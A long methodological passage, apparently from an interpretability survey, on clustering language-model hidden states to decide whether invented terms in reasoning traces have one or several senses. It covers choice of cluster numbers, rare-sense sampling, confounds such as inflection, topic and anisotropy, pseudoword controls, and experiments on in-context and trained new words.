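Density-based methods such as HDBSCAN don't take $k$ as an input, but their settings largely determine it. The minimum cluster size sets the rarest sense that the method can find. If it is five, and only three occurrences of "watchers" refer to human readers, those three can only be labelled noise or join another cluster. A second setting controls how many close neighbours a point needs to count as part of a dense region, and raising it turns more occurrences into noise. The standard Python version returns a single cluster only if the analyst turns on `allow_single_cluster`, so leaving it off rules out in advance the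 possibility that the term has only one sense.

A Dirichlet-process mixture treats the number of clusters as unknown and estimates it along with their positions. Before the model considers the vectors, each occurrence joins an existing cluster with a probability proportional to the cluster's size, or starts a new one with a probability proportional to a setting $\alpha$. For $n$ occurrences, the expected number of clusters is then

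$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\alpha}{\alpha + i - 1}$$

A Dirichlet process mixture model estimates the number of clusters from the activation vectors and a starting assumption set by the parameter $\alpha$. For 100 occurrences of the term, the expected number of clusters before using the vectors is 1.5 for $\alpha = 0.1$, 5.2 for $\alpha = 1$ and 24 for $\alpha = 10$. With a small sample, this assumption can still affect the final estimate a lot. These models also tend to add a few tiny clusters that an analyst could mistake for rare senses. It is worth running the model with several values of $\alpha$ and trusting only the clusters that persist.

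AutoSense, a system that Abdine and colleagues include in their comparison, starts with a set of candidate senses and discards any that end up with no occurrences. It scored 24.6 on SemEval-2010, while Amrami and Goldberg's method scored 53.6 with seven clusters. The scoring favors many clusters, which probably widened the difference.

### Sample size and rare senses

No rule can find a sense that hardly appears in the sample. If occurrences are independent, a sense that makes up 2% of uses appears fewer than three times in 100 occurrences about 68% of the time, and not at all about 13% of the time. This is the chance of getting fewer than three occurrences for several shares and sample sizes:

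| Share of uses | 30 occurrences | 100 occurrences | 300 occurrences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 98% | 68% | 6% |
| 5% | 81% | 12% | under 0.1% |
| 10% | 41% | 0.2% | under 0.1% |
| 20% | 4% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

An analyst needs about 310 occurrences of a term to have a 95% chance of seeing at least three examples of a sense that makes up 2% of its uses. Three examples are barely enough for a person to notice a pattern, and most of the rules above need far more.

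Rare senses are usually even easier to miss in practice, because occurrences in the same trace are not independent. If 100 occurrences come from 20 traces that each use only one sense, a sense that appears in 2% of traces has about a two-thirds chance of being absent from the sample. Adding traces therefore helps much more than adding occurrences from the same traces.

An analyst who reports one cluster should therefore also report how rare a sense could have been missed. With 100 independent occurrences, the analyst can reasonably say that a second sense with a 10% share would have appeared in the sample, but not that no rarer sense exists. The rule may still fail to detect a sense that does appear. To check this, the analyst can take an ordinary word with two clear senses, keep 90 uses of one and 10 of the other, and run the same procedure. If it returns one cluster there too, finding one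 cluster for the invented term is little evidence against a second sense with a 10% share.

### Splitting too far, then merging

K-means with $k = 2$ may put a rare sense in the same cluster as a common one. One way to reduce this risk is to start with more clusters than needed, such as $k = 10$, so that rare senses are more likely to get their own, and then merge the clusters that represent the same sense.

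The merging step then needs a rule for which clusters to join. Suppose we cut each of the two point sets into four clusters. In B, the points on either side of every cut are 2 apart, the same as neighbours within a cluster, so we have no reason to keep any of the cuts. In A, the points on either side of the middle cut are 6 apart, but those at the other two cuts are only 1 apart. If we merge clusters wherever there is no gap between them, we get one cluster in B and two in A.

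For an invented term, readers can compare passages from neighbouring clusters, and the analyst can look for a gap between those clusters in held-out traces. Ten clusters make 45 pairs, so a few will seem to have a gap by chance, and a stricter p-value threshold is sensible. The readers should also see some pairs of passages from the same cluster, without being told which pairs these are, to show how often they would separate uses that the algorithm kept together.

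Amrami and Goldberg's 2019 system uses a simpler rule, which keeps a cluster as a "strong" sense if it is the main sense of at least two occurrences and merges weaker clusters into the strong ones. When Mosolova and colleagues adapted the system to words with very few occurrences, sometimes no cluster was strong. In those cases, putting all the occurrences in one cluster scored better than keeping every cluster. A rule like this removes one-off uses, which is fine for a benchmark, but someone studying a model's behaviour should read those uses before discarding them.

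### Reporting a hierarchy

Agglomerative clustering produces a full tree of merges, so the analyst can report the tree and the evidence for each branch instead of choosing one number. Tibshirani and Walther did this for gene measurements from 85 breast cancer patients, in which earlier researchers had identified four classes of tumour. Cutting the tree into two, three and four clusters gave prediction strengths of 0.53, 0.42 and 0.34, which would suggest a single group. But when they used k-means to measure how well each pair of the four classes in the tree separated, one pair scored 0.92 and another 0.59. The clearest split isn't always the broadest, as the top division of the tree, between two classes and the other two, also scored 0.59.

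A tree for "watchers" might first separate people from programs, then divide the people into readers of the trace and staff who run tests. If the first split had a prediction strength of 0.9 and a visible gap, and the second had 0.6 and no gap, the analyst could report two senses, people and programs, with continuous variation within the people sense. Readers who need finer or coarser distinctions could use a different level of the tree.

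## Studies of clusters that do not follow meaning

A term's occurrences can form tight, well-separated clusters even if the term means the same thing in all of them. A hidden state contains much of what helps the model predict the next token, including the grammar, subject and style of the text. Fan, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium Is Not the Message*, describe a document's vector as a sum of such parts. A simplified version for one occurrence of a term is

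$$x_i = m_i + c_i + e_i$$

where $m_i$ depends on the term's meaning, $c_i$ on some other property, such as the kind of task, and $e_i$ on everything else. If two occurrences have the same meaning, $m_i$ cancels when we subtract one vector from the other, but any difference in $c_i$ remains. Many of these other properties have no intermediate values. A noun is either singular or plural, for example, so its number can produce a gap as clean as the one between the two senses of *crane*. A test for gaps can't tell which kind of gap it has found.

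### Spelling and inflection

Laicher, Kurtyigit and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining and Improving BERT Performance on Lexical Semantic Change Detection*, measured what BERT's clusters reflect. They used English and German sentences from two periods, with human judgments that grouped each word's uses by sense. They clustered BERT's vectors for each word and computed the adjusted Rand index between the clusters and several sets of labels. These are the English results:

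| Labels | Clusters, layer 1 | Clusters, layer 12 | Clusters, layer 12, dictionary form substituted | Human senses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human senses | 0.022 | 0.116 | 0.158 | – |
| Form of the word | 0.907 | 0.389 | 0.077 | 0.017 |
| Source corpus | 0.019 | 0.078 | 0.082 | 0.018 |
| Position in the sentence | 0.001 | 0.012 | 0.015 | −0.002 |

In the first layer, the clusters mostly separated forms such as singular and plural. Even in the last layer, they matched the word's form more than three times as closely as its sense. The human-labelled senses hardly matched the forms at all (last column), so a link between form and sense does not explain this result.

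The German word *Ackergerät* (farm equipment) had an older spelling, *Ackergeräth*. The two spellings fell into separate clusters, which divided further by inflection. Because the older spelling appears mostly in the older corpus, an analyst could mistake the split by spelling for a change in meaning over time.

Laicher and colleagues then replaced each target word with its dictionary form and left the rest of the sentence unchanged. This removed most of the effect of word form and brought the clusters somewhat closer to the human-labeled senses. The clusters still matched the source corpus at least as closely as before, so correcting one influence can leave another in place.

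Causal models also keep information about inflection. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, trained simple classifiers to predict a word's inflection from its hidden state in 25 models, most of them causal. For English, accuracy stayed at about 0.9 to 1.0 in every layer. It was 0.4 to 0.6 lower when they gave each word form a random label, so the classifiers were not just memorising words. Clustering activations from a deeper layer therefore won't remove inflection. But a classifier can find information that barely affects the distances between activations, so these results don't establish that a causal model's clusters follow inflection as closely as BERT's do.

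Misspellings can also change a word's vector. In *Semantics or spelling?*, Matthews, Starr and van Schijndel (2024) replaced one random character in each of about 68,000 words, such as changing "river bank" to "river bawk". They report that one such change can remove 60% of the similarity to the original vector, and that words with fewer tokens are more sensitive.

To test whether the form of an invented term causes the clusters, the analyst can change "watcher", "Watchers" and "watchers" to one form and recompute the vectors. In a causal model, it is best to change only the occurrence being read, because this leaves the earlier tokens' states unchanged. If the clusters remain, the form of the term at that occurrence didn't cause them. If they disappear, the form may still have been a clue to meaning. "Watcher" might always refer to a program and "watchers" to people, so the analyst should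 read the passages before dismissing the split.

### Grammar and source text

Kutuzov, Velldal and Øvrelid (2022), in *Contextualized language models for semantic change detection*, looked for English words whose meaning changed between the 1960s and the 2000s. They compared the vectors of 690 words from one decade to the next, using ELMo, an older network that reads text in both directions. The method worked for *cell*, which gained a cluster for mobile phones in the 2000s. But none of the ten largest changes was a clear case of a word gaining or losing a sense. To find out why, they plotted the vectors for several words and read about 20 sentences from each visible cluster.

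One cluster of *indirectly* consisted of 27 sentences from a single text about executives' shareholdings, such as "holds 300 Class A shares indirectly". A cluster of *mg* came from recipes that listed "mg cholesterol", a phrase that appeared over 100 times in each of the last two decades and never before. *Phone* had three clusters in every decade, for its use as a subject ("the phone rang"), as an object ("grabbed the phone") and before another noun ("phone number"). The third cluster would probably be less distinct in a causal model, because the activation at *phone* can't depend on the word that follows.

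*Banish* is harder to classify. It had a separate cluster because one novel has a character called Banish and the researchers had converted all the text to lower case. They accept that one could call this a new sense. A similar problem could arise in coding traces if "scoreboard" is sometimes a variable name. Whether that counts as another sense depends on why someone is studying the term.

Some words, such as *progressive*, had high change scores in every decade because their contexts are varied. Kutuzov and colleagues suggest comparing random subsets of a word's uses from the same decade. If the word's uses differ as much within a decade as between decades, its meaning probably hasn't changed. An analyst can similarly check whether a term's vectors differ more between two kinds of task than between random halves of the traces from one kind of task.

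A more drastic remedy is to train the model to ignore form and grammar. Mosolova and colleagues report that Yavas and colleagues (2024) did this with BERT before clustering senses. For an invented term, such training would alter the activations that the analyst wants to study.

### Topic and kind of task

Topic strongly affects hidden states in causal models. *Embracing Anisotropy* (Roh, Cho and Kim, 2026) found that the hidden states for exam questions from 14 school subjects formed distinct clusters by subject across layers. Even single dimensions could distinguish subjects. In Gemma 2 2B, one dimension had high values at biology terms like "ATP" and "phosphorylation", and another at numbers and arithmetic symbols. Questions from different subjects also used different words, so this is only indirect evidence that the vectors for one word would split by subject.

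Ethayarajh (2019) found in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* that words like *the*, *of* and *to* had some of the most varied vectors in BERT, ELMo and GPT-2, although they don't have many distinct senses. Ethayarajh concluded that the variety of a word's contexts causes this variation, rather than the number of its senses. Varied contexts could produce one broad cloud of vectors, or two clusters if the contexts come from only two kinds of task.

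Fan and colleagues' study is the closest parallel to a sample of traces from different tasks. They clustered congressional bill summaries, newspaper articles and executive orders, which people had labelled with 21 policy topics. The clusters partly followed the type of document. For bills and newspapers, removing information about the source raised the adjusted Rand index between one model's clusters and the topics from 0.171 to 0.328. All ten models improved on this pair of sources, but for newspapers and executive orders, one model's index rose only from 0.099 to 0.101.

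They removed the source with a method that Belrose and colleagues introduced in *LEACE* (2023). It changes the vectors as little as possible while ensuring that no linear classifier can predict a chosen label from them. With two labels, this means giving both groups the same average vector.

An analyst could remove the effect of the kind of task in the same way, but Fan and colleagues warn that the method can distort content that is correlated with the label. Suppose "scoreboard" appears 40 times in coding traces and 40 times in traces about games. It means a grading program in 32 of the coding uses and 8 of the game uses, and a game's score in the rest. Suppose also that all the grading uses lie at 1 on a line and all the score uses at −1, so the task has no effect. The average is 0.6 for coding and −0.6 for games. Subtracting each task's average moves the grading uses to 0.4 in coding and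 1.6 in games, and the score uses to −1.6 in coding and −0.4 in games. Grading uses from the two tasks are now 1.2 apart, while the coding traces' grading uses and the game traces' score uses are only 0.8 apart.

It is probably safer to estimate the task's effect from many ordinary words in the same traces and then remove that effect from the term's vectors. This estimate doesn't depend on the term's own meanings, although the task may affect different words differently.

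### Distorted distances and how to correct them

Even without these influences, raw distances can be misleading because hidden states crowd into a narrow cone, a property called anisotropy. Ethayarajh found that the average cosine between randomly chosen words in GPT-2 was already about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8. Proposed causes include a shift that all the vectors share, the way attention works and the training algorithm.

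A single large dimension is enough to produce this effect. The vectors (100, 3) and (100, −3) have opposite values in the second dimension, but their cosine is 0.998. In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) calculated how much each dimension contributes to the average cosine. In GPT-2's last layer, three of the 768 dimensions contributed 97% of it. Cosines computed from the other 765 dimensions explained only 23% of the variation in the original cosines.

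The problem persists in newer models. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann, 2026) reports average cosines of 0.86 to 0.99 between random hidden states in the layers it compared across 21 causal models. In Qwen3-8B, two principal components held 98% of the variance, while OPT-6.7B needed 3,477 to reach that share. Both models had an average cosine of 0.99, so a high average cosine doesn't always mean that a few directions hold most of the variance. An analyst should therefore check both the average cosine and how the variance is spread across components.

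Timkey and van Schijndel tested four corrections by comparing the corrected similarities with people's ratings of how similar words are:

| Correction | What it does | Effect on the match with ratings | What it may destroy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centring | Subtracts the average vector | Large gains in most models, but not in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet | The term's shared direction, if the average comes from its own occurrences |
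| Standardising | Also divides each dimension by its standard deviation | The most consistent gains, except in BERT's early layers | The extra weight of a dimension that varies a lot because it carries meaning |
| Removing leading components | Centres, then deletes the directions with the most variation | Usually helped, but not in the last layers of RoBERTa and GPT-2 | Any difference in sense along those directions |
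| Ranking | Replaces each value with its rank within the vector | Helped in every layer, but often less | The size of the differences |

These ratings compare different words, so the results don't establish which correction is best for separating uses of one word.

Centring changes cosines but not straight-line distances, because it moves every point by the same amount. K-means therefore gives the same clusters with or without centring. Centring is also not enough if the large dimension varies. If the first value in the example above ranged from 90 to 110, centred vectors would still differ by up to 20 in that dimension, against 6 in the second. Standardising would put the two dimensions on the same scale, but it would also amplify any dimension that contains only noise.

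The averages and components should be computed from a wide sample of other words, because centring a term's vectors on their own average leaves them pointing in all directions. If 30 centred vectors have equal length, the average cosine between pairs is −1/29, whether the term has one tight sense or several. Removing components computed from the term's own vectors is worse, because if the term has two distinct senses, the first component may be the direction that separates them.

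The sample should leave out the first tokens of each text. In an example from Roh and colleagues, one dimension of Gemma 2 2B reaches 2,048 at the marker that opens the text and 147 at the word "biology". If the sample included many opening markers, the standard deviation would be so large that standardising would almost erase the differences between ordinary words.

It is unclear how much meaning the dominant dimensions carry. Timkey and van Schijndel found that setting them to zero in GPT-2's last layer barely changed its predictions. But Roh and colleagues set a single dimension to zero in every layer of Qwen3-8B, and when they chose the most damaging dimension for each subject, average accuracy on exam questions fell from 73% to 22%. The second test was much more disruptive, so the results don't necessarily conflict. They suggest that deleting large dimensions by default is risky, whereas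 standardising at least keeps them.

Holmström and colleagues found that the leading components can leave out important information. In the affected layers of Qwen3 and two other models, a classifier could not identify the language of the text from the leading components but was 96–99% accurate from the remaining ones. If an analyst reduces the vectors to a few dimensions without standardising them first, the reduced data may contain little more than the outlier dimensions.

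### Controls for an invented term

Suppose the 80 occurrences of "scoreboard" form two clusters that almost perfectly match the two kinds of task. To test whether the task alone could produce this split, the analyst can run the same analysis on ordinary words that keep one meaning in both tasks, such as "result" or "problem". These control words should come from the same paragraphs as the term, because the term may tend to appear in passages especially typical of each task. They should also match the term in part of speech, number of tokens, and number of occurrences in each task.

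Garí Soler and Apidianaki found that a word's vectors can be more varied if the word has other dictionary senses, even when those senses aren't used. So if the model's term is an ordinary word like "seat", some of the control words should have several dictionary senses but be used in only one sense in these traces. If the term is a coined string, rare technical words are probably the closest match.

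If the clusters for "scoreboard" have an adjusted Rand index of 0.9 with the task labels, and those for the control words have 0.8 to 0.95, the split is not evidence of two senses. If the controls mostly score below 0.3, the term differs between the tasks by more than their topics would explain. With 19 control words, a term that behaved like them would have a 1 in 20 chance of scoring highest. If every word scores close to 1, the index can't rank them, and the analyst should compare their separability instead. Including a word like "move", which means different things for files and for chess pieces, also tests whether the analysis can detect a real difference.

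Comparing the clusters with task labels is more informative if readers have also grouped the passages by meaning. If the clusters have an index of 0.9 with the task labels and the readers' groups have only 0.2, the clusters follow the task much more closely than the meaning does. If the readers' groups also have 0.9, the clusters' close match with the task isn't evidence against a difference in sense. The analyst can make the same comparison with labels for inflection, grammatical role, source trace and position in the trace.

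Clustering the coding traces alone removes the difference between the two tasks. If the term's occurrences still form two clusters, and readers who haven't seen the clusters divide the passages the same way by meaning, that is evidence for two senses, especially if the game traces divide in the same way. If neither task's traces divide, the term may have one sense overall or a different one in each task. The most useful passages to read are then the exceptions, such as coding uses that fall in the game cluster. If these uses mean a game's score, they support a difference in sense, unless the passages are also about games.

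When every coding use has one meaning and every game use has another, the analyst can't separate the effect of meaning from that of the task using the existing traces. This would take new traces from tasks that combine coding and games, such as writing a chess program that has to pass hidden tests. "Scoreboard" could then refer to the game's score in one sentence and the grader in the next, while the topic stays nearly the same. If the two uses still form separate clusters, and control words from the same sentences don't, a difference in sense is the more likely explanation.

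## Experiments with words whose meaning the experimenter set

Researchers can't check the clusters for terms like "watchers" and "scoreboard" against known meanings, but they can for words whose meanings they set themselves. They can disguise ordinary words, give familiar words new roles in a prompt, or train a new word into a model.

### Pseudowords

A pseudoword is one string that replaces two ordinary words throughout a text. In an example from *Similarity-Based Approaches to Natural Language Processing*, "make plans" and "take action" become "{make, take} plans" and "{make, take} action". The original text shows which word each occurrence replaced, so every occurrence has a correct label and no annotator has to decide what counts as a sense. The experimenter can also pick two words with the same frequency and part of speech, so that neither property helps tell them apart.

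Schütze's merged phrases, such as *wide range* and *consulting firm*, were an early example of words whose meaning the experimenter set. Cecchini, Riedl and Biemann (2017) built 1,225 pseudowords to compare four clustering algorithms. *A comparison of graph-based word sense induction clustering algorithms* (Cecchini, Riedl and colleagues, 2018) extended the comparison to many more.

To calibrate a method for an invented term, the analyst can take two ordinary words from the same traces and replace both with a made-up string that has as many tokens as the term. The analyst then runs the model on the changed text, clusters the hidden states at the string, and compares the clusters with the original words at every layer. Replacing every occurrence is best, because otherwise the model could still use the original word from earlier in the trace, and the string would be appearing for the first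 time, which is rarely true of a recurring term.

Different mixtures test different parts of the method:

| What the string replaces | Correct result | What a wrong result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| One word with a single meaning | One cluster | The rule for choosing $k$ splits too readily |
| Two unrelated words, equally often | Two clusters | The layer or algorithm doesn't suit these traces |
| Two unrelated words, 90 uses to 10 | Two clusters, one small | The method misses rare senses |
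| Two near-synonyms, such as *error* and *mistake* | One cluster | The clusters follow small differences in context |
| A chain such as *guess*, *estimate*, *calculation*, *proof* | No clear gap | The method cuts a diffuse sense into pieces |

The chain is an attempt to build a diffuse sense. The correct answer is less certain for it than for the other kinds, because separate words may themselves create gaps. With a few dozen pseudowords of each kind, the analyst can choose the settings on half of them and check those settings on the rest.

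Random pairs of words behave like homonyms, which makes the task look easier than it is. Merging two words with related meanings gives a harder test, such as using *lack* and *shortfall* to stand in for two senses of *deficiency*.

Pseudowords also can't reproduce what a model learned about a term in training. The model wrote each passage using an ordinary word and processes the pseudoword only when it reads the text with that word replaced, so any difference between the clusters has to come from the context. A method that fails on pseudowords will probably fail on the real term too, but a method that works on pseudowords won't necessarily work on the real term.

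*Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy* (2016) describes an experiment that merged random pairs of words into pseudowords throughout Wikipedia, then trained one fixed vector for each pseudoword. Each vector was close to the one predicted from the two original words' vectors. The cosine between the trained and predicted vectors stayed above 0.7 even when pseudowords replaced about 90% of the vocabulary. A language model's input vector for a term with two senses may mix them in the same way.

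### Familiar words with new roles

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025, *ICLR*) tested whether a model changes its vector for a familiar word when the context gives that word a new role. They placed 16 unrelated words, such as *apple*, *bird*, *sand* and *math*, at random on a four-by-four grid. They then generated a random walk, in which each word is a neighbour of the one before, and had Llama-3.1-8B read the sequence without showing it the grid.

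They averaged each word's hidden states over the most recent 50 tokens and measured whether neighbours on the grid had similar vectors:

$$E = \sum_{i,j} A_{ij}\, \lVert h_i - h_j \rVert^2$$

Here $h_i$ is the average vector of word $i$, and $A_{ij}$ is 1 if words $i$ and $j$ are neighbours and 0 otherwise. $E$ fell as the model read more of the walk and reached its minimum shortly before the model became good at predicting a valid next word. By then, a plot of the layer 26 vectors along their two main directions of variation looked like the grid. In a similar test with words on a ring, *apple* and *orange* were close together at layer 6 but almost opposite each other at layer 26, matching their positions on the ring.

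A word's ordinary meaning can still dominate the activations after an experimenter gives it a new one. When Park and colleagues put the days of the week in a scrambled order, the model learned to follow the new order, but the first two principal components still showed the normal week. The new order appeared only in the third and fourth. An analyst who plots "seat" and other reused words on the first two components might therefore see only their dictionary meanings.

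*In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (Arditi, 2026) gives a simpler explanation for the grid. Some attention heads, the parallel attention operations within a layer, copy information from the previous token into the current one. In a random walk the previous word is always a neighbour, so each word's average vector includes some information about its neighbours. Arditi took 16 random vectors and added to each the average of its neighbours on the grid, which was enough to produce a grid-like plot.

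Switching off the 32 heads in Llama that attend most to the previous token destroyed the grid in its hidden states and cut accuracy from about 0.90 to 0.30. Switching off 32 random heads left accuracy at about 0.85. These heads don't fully explain the grid, because they work from the start of the text and the grid appears only after many tokens. In *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*, jackransome replicated the original finding and tried to reconcile the two accounts.

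In another of Arditi's plots, occurrences of the same word formed separate clusters depending on the word before, so *math* after *plane* lay apart from *math* after *egg*. The preceding token therefore belongs among the labels an analyst compares with a term's clusters, even in a late layer.

A model can also encode a new role without being able to use it. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) repeated the random-walk test on four open models. The models usually predicted a valid next word when they continued the walk directly. They struggled when the walk was in the user's message and a few formatting tokens came before the answer, even though their hidden states reflected the layout about equally well in both cases.

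Lepori and colleagues then followed the walk with examples of a rule, such as "move two steps down the grid", and asked the models to apply it to a new word. The words' vectors reflected the grid less well in these examples than in the walk. Within the same text, a word's vectors had therefore partly lost its position on the grid by the point where the task required it.

### New names for actions in a reasoning trace

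In *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models*, Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues (2026) studied words with new meanings in long reasoning traces. They used QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, and BlocksWorld, a planning puzzle in which the solver picks up, puts down, stacks and unstacks blocks. In the "mystery" version, unrelated words replace the names of the actions and conditions. "Attack" might mean picking up a block, and "succumb" putting one down. The prompt gives the rules for each action but never mentions stacking.

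The researchers combined 300 puzzles with 15 sets of names, or "namings". QwQ solved 96% of the puzzles with ordinary names and about a third with the first mystery naming. Accuracy was lowest, at 5%, when the actions were "plant", "harvest", "nurture" and "prune". The researchers suggest that when names already belong together, the model finds it harder to set aside their ordinary meanings. When the names were random strings, the model recognised the puzzle and solved 65%, so the researchers left that naming out of their analysis of vectors.

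The prompt supplies and defines these names, so QwQ didn't invent them. But it uses them repeatedly in traces of 15,000 to 20,000 tokens, with meanings that are known and far from the ordinary ones.

For action $a$ in naming $N$, at layer $L$ and position $T$, the researchers found every mention of the action in the 100 tokens up to $T$ across a batch of traces. (An appendix gives the window as 200 tokens.) They then averaged the hidden states:

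$$r_a^{N,L,T} = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{s \in S} \left( \frac{1}{|s|} \sum_{i \in s} h_i^L \right)$$

Here $S$ is the set of mentions, and each $s$ contains the tokens of one mention plus the token just before it. They repeated this every 200 tokens and centred the results by subtracting the average over all the actions $A$ in the same naming:

$$\tilde r_a^{N,L,T} = r_a^{N,L,T} - \frac{1}{|A|} \sum_{a' \in A} r_{a'}^{N,L,T}$$

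Centring removes whatever the actions share at that point in the trace, such as the style of the text. The researchers also averaged each action's centred vectors over all the namings to cancel what was specific to one set of names.

Vectors for the same action under different names became more alike as the traces went on, and the similarity levelled off near 7,000 tokens. Around then, the model usually stops examining single actions and starts building sequences of them. At layer 40, the vectors grouped by what the action does, whatever its name. Vectors for different actions also moved apart, partly because of the centring. The four centred vectors add up to zero, so when the one for "attack" comes to match the average for picking up, its similarity to the other three averages has to fall.

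QwQ's base model, which lacks the reasoning training, showed nearly the same change when it read QwQ's traces, though slightly more slowly. So the change seems to come from reading a long text rather than from learning to reason. This is encouraging for outsiders who must use an open model to read a closed model's traces, provided that the trace itself establishes the term's meaning. The result may not hold for an unrelated model, though, because QwQ is much more similar to its own base model.

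To find out whether the late vectors help the model, Kharlapenko and colleagues collected them from 40 solved puzzles. They mixed them into the hidden states for the same actions between tokens 1,500 and 2,500 of other puzzles:

$$h' = \tfrac{2}{3}\, h + \tfrac{1}{3}\, v$$

where $h$ is the original state and $v$ the late vector. They rescaled $h'$ to the length of $h$ and let the model continue. With vectors averaged over the namings, accuracy rose by 1.8 percentage points at layer 20 and 1.4 at layer 40. Random vectors lowered it by 0.4 points at layer 20. The largest gain for any one naming was 11 points, at the layer that suited it best.

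This is modest evidence that the late vectors help. The researchers ran one-sided tests on eight combinations of layer and vector type, and the smallest p-value was 0.021, so none would stay significant after a standard correction for eight tests. In the later layers, giving each action another action's vector raised accuracy about as much as giving it the correct one. In a separate test, subtracting the correct vectors lowered accuracy by 2.9 points more than subtracting mismatched ones, which is better evidence that the match between vector and action matters.

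The namings could also be used to test sense induction, though the researchers didn't use them this way. "Decode" means picking up a block in one naming and unstacking it in another, while "whisper" means picking up a block in two namings. If a method works, the pooled occurrences of "decode" should form two clusters and those of "whisper" only one. If "whisper" also splits, the clusters probably reflect the other words in each naming.

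### Drift within a trace

The rules for "attack" stay the same throughout a trace, but the word's average vector changes for thousands of tokens. An analyst who pools all the occurrences could mistake this drift for one diffuse sense or two tight ones.

Suppose a 16,000-token trace uses a term evenly throughout, and the term's vector levels off at 7,000 tokens. About 44% of the occurrences come from the period of change and 56% from after it. Together they would form a compact group with a long tail, which might pass for one diffuse sense. If the term is rare in the middle of the trace, the same drift could leave an early group and a late group with a gap between them. (How far single occurrences spread is unclear, because Kharlapenko and colleagues averaged over many traces.)

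*Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports that a model may represent a piece of information as factual at the start of a conversation and as non-factual at the end, so drift can be more than gradual refinement. Representations of information relevant to the conversation changed, while those of generic information mostly stayed the same. A term central to a trace may therefore drift more than the ordinary words around it.

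The simplest check is to plot each occurrence's cluster against its position, one trace at a time. Drift mostly goes in one direction, so if a trace moves from the first cluster to the second and back several times, drift alone is unlikely to explain it, though a change of topic still could.

The analyst can also measure the effect of position with pairs of occurrences from different traces:

$$\Delta = \bar d_{EL} - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\bar d_{EE} + \bar d_{LL}\right)$$

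Here $\bar d_{EE}$ is the average distance between two early occurrences, $\bar d_{LL}$ between two late ones, and $\bar d_{EL}$ between an early and a late one. If position makes no difference, $\Delta$ is close to zero. The occurrences compared should come from different traces because neighbouring passages in the same trace are already alike. A high $\Delta$ may still reflect the stage of the task, since QwQ's traces tend to begin with exploration and end with checking a plan. Measuring $\Delta$ for matched control words from the same passages shows how much of it is due to the stage.

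If drift seems likely, the analyst can cluster only the late occurrences. If two groups remain, they need another explanation. If the groups disappear and readers find the same meaning in early and late passages, the report should describe one sense whose vector changes during the trace. The centring that Kharlapenko and colleagues used may also reduce the drift if the trace has several recurring terms, because it removes any movement the terms share.

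An experiment can separate the effect of a passage's content from the effect of its position. The analyst copies the same paragraph containing the term into the trace after 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 tokens, and records the term's vector each time. Since the paragraph doesn't change, any change in the vector comes from the text before it. If the vector moves from one cluster to the other, the split depends at least partly on how much text comes before the term. A reader should still check whether the earlier text changed what the term refers to, because then the new vector might reflect a real change of meaning.

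### New words trained into a model

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, added new words to Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small open model. They gave each word its own input vector and trained only that vector. The training prompts ended with a request like "Give me a {neologism} answer", and the preferred responses had a chosen property, such as being one sentence long. Each vector started as a copy of the one for "accurate" or "single", so that the starting point gave no hint of the intended meaning.

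They then asked the model what the new word meant and tested the answer by putting it in the prompt in place of the word. They call this plug-in evaluation. The score is the share of the gap between normal behaviour and the training examples that the prompt closes:

$$\frac{x - \text{base}}{\text{training} - \text{base}}$$

where $x$ is the result with the word or its description. For example, normal answers averaged 42.9 sentences and the one-sentence training examples 1.2, so an average of 22 sentences would close about half of the gap. The table gives the scores for the trained word, the best of four synonyms that the model suggested, and a longer description:

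| Trained meaning | Starting word | Synonyms the model gave | Trained word | Best synonym | Longer description |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | accurate | detailed, extensive, lengthy, prolific | 36% | 13% | 39% |
| Short answers | accurate | exact, precise, accurate, identical | 105% | 57% | 110% |
| One-sentence answers | accurate | statement, declaration, record, text | 98% | 86% | 98% |
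| Frequent use of "like" | single | solitary, lone, isolated, single | 103% | 5% | 32% |
| Flattery | single | unmatched, unrivaled, uncommon, unique | 103% | 25% | 100% |
| Refusals | single | ineffective, unproductive, inefficient, nonfunctional | 95% | 44% | 76% |
| Wrong answers | single | small, tiny, little, mini | 103% | 24% | 127% |

Several sets of synonyms seem to describe the starting word instead of the trained meaning. "Solitary", "lone" and "isolated" are reasonable synonyms for "single" but have nothing to do with using "like" often. A model asked about an ordinary word that it uses in a new way could also mistakenly describe the dictionary meaning.

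The longer descriptions did much better, but a stronger model wrote them by summarising Gemma's answers to twelve questions as a prompt. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that for "like", the stronger model's summary may reflect how often Gemma used the word in its answers.

A description can also work even if people would reject it based on its dictionary meaning. Gemma once suggested "lack" when asked for synonyms of the word for one-sentence answers. Asking it for "a lack answer" cut the average length from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and the phrase also shortened Gemini-2.5-Flash's answers.

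Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025) repeated the method on Mistral 7B in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*. They used one word for short answers and another, "~kidmode", for answers suited to children. When they asked what "~kidmode" answers were, the model sometimes coined strings, including "Poornessily", which it explained as making things simple and easy to understand. They suspect that these strings were attempts to write "~kidmode", a word the model had seen only in prompts. If so, a string produced by accident can still stand for a meaning the model has learned.

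Plug-in evaluation can test the definitions that models give for their own terms. For example, GPT-5 gives varying explanations of "marinade". An experimenter with access to the model could replace the word in a trace with each explanation and see which one leaves the model's next steps unchanged.

These experiments gave each new word one meaning and didn't cluster its hidden states. One extension is to train a word with two known senses, so that it means a short answer for coding questions and a flattering answer for all others. To model a diffuse sense, another word could mean an answer whose ideal length varies smoothly with the difficulty of the question. Hewitt and colleagues prevented the model from writing the new words, so an experiment on reasoning traces would need to let the model write them and include them in the training responses.

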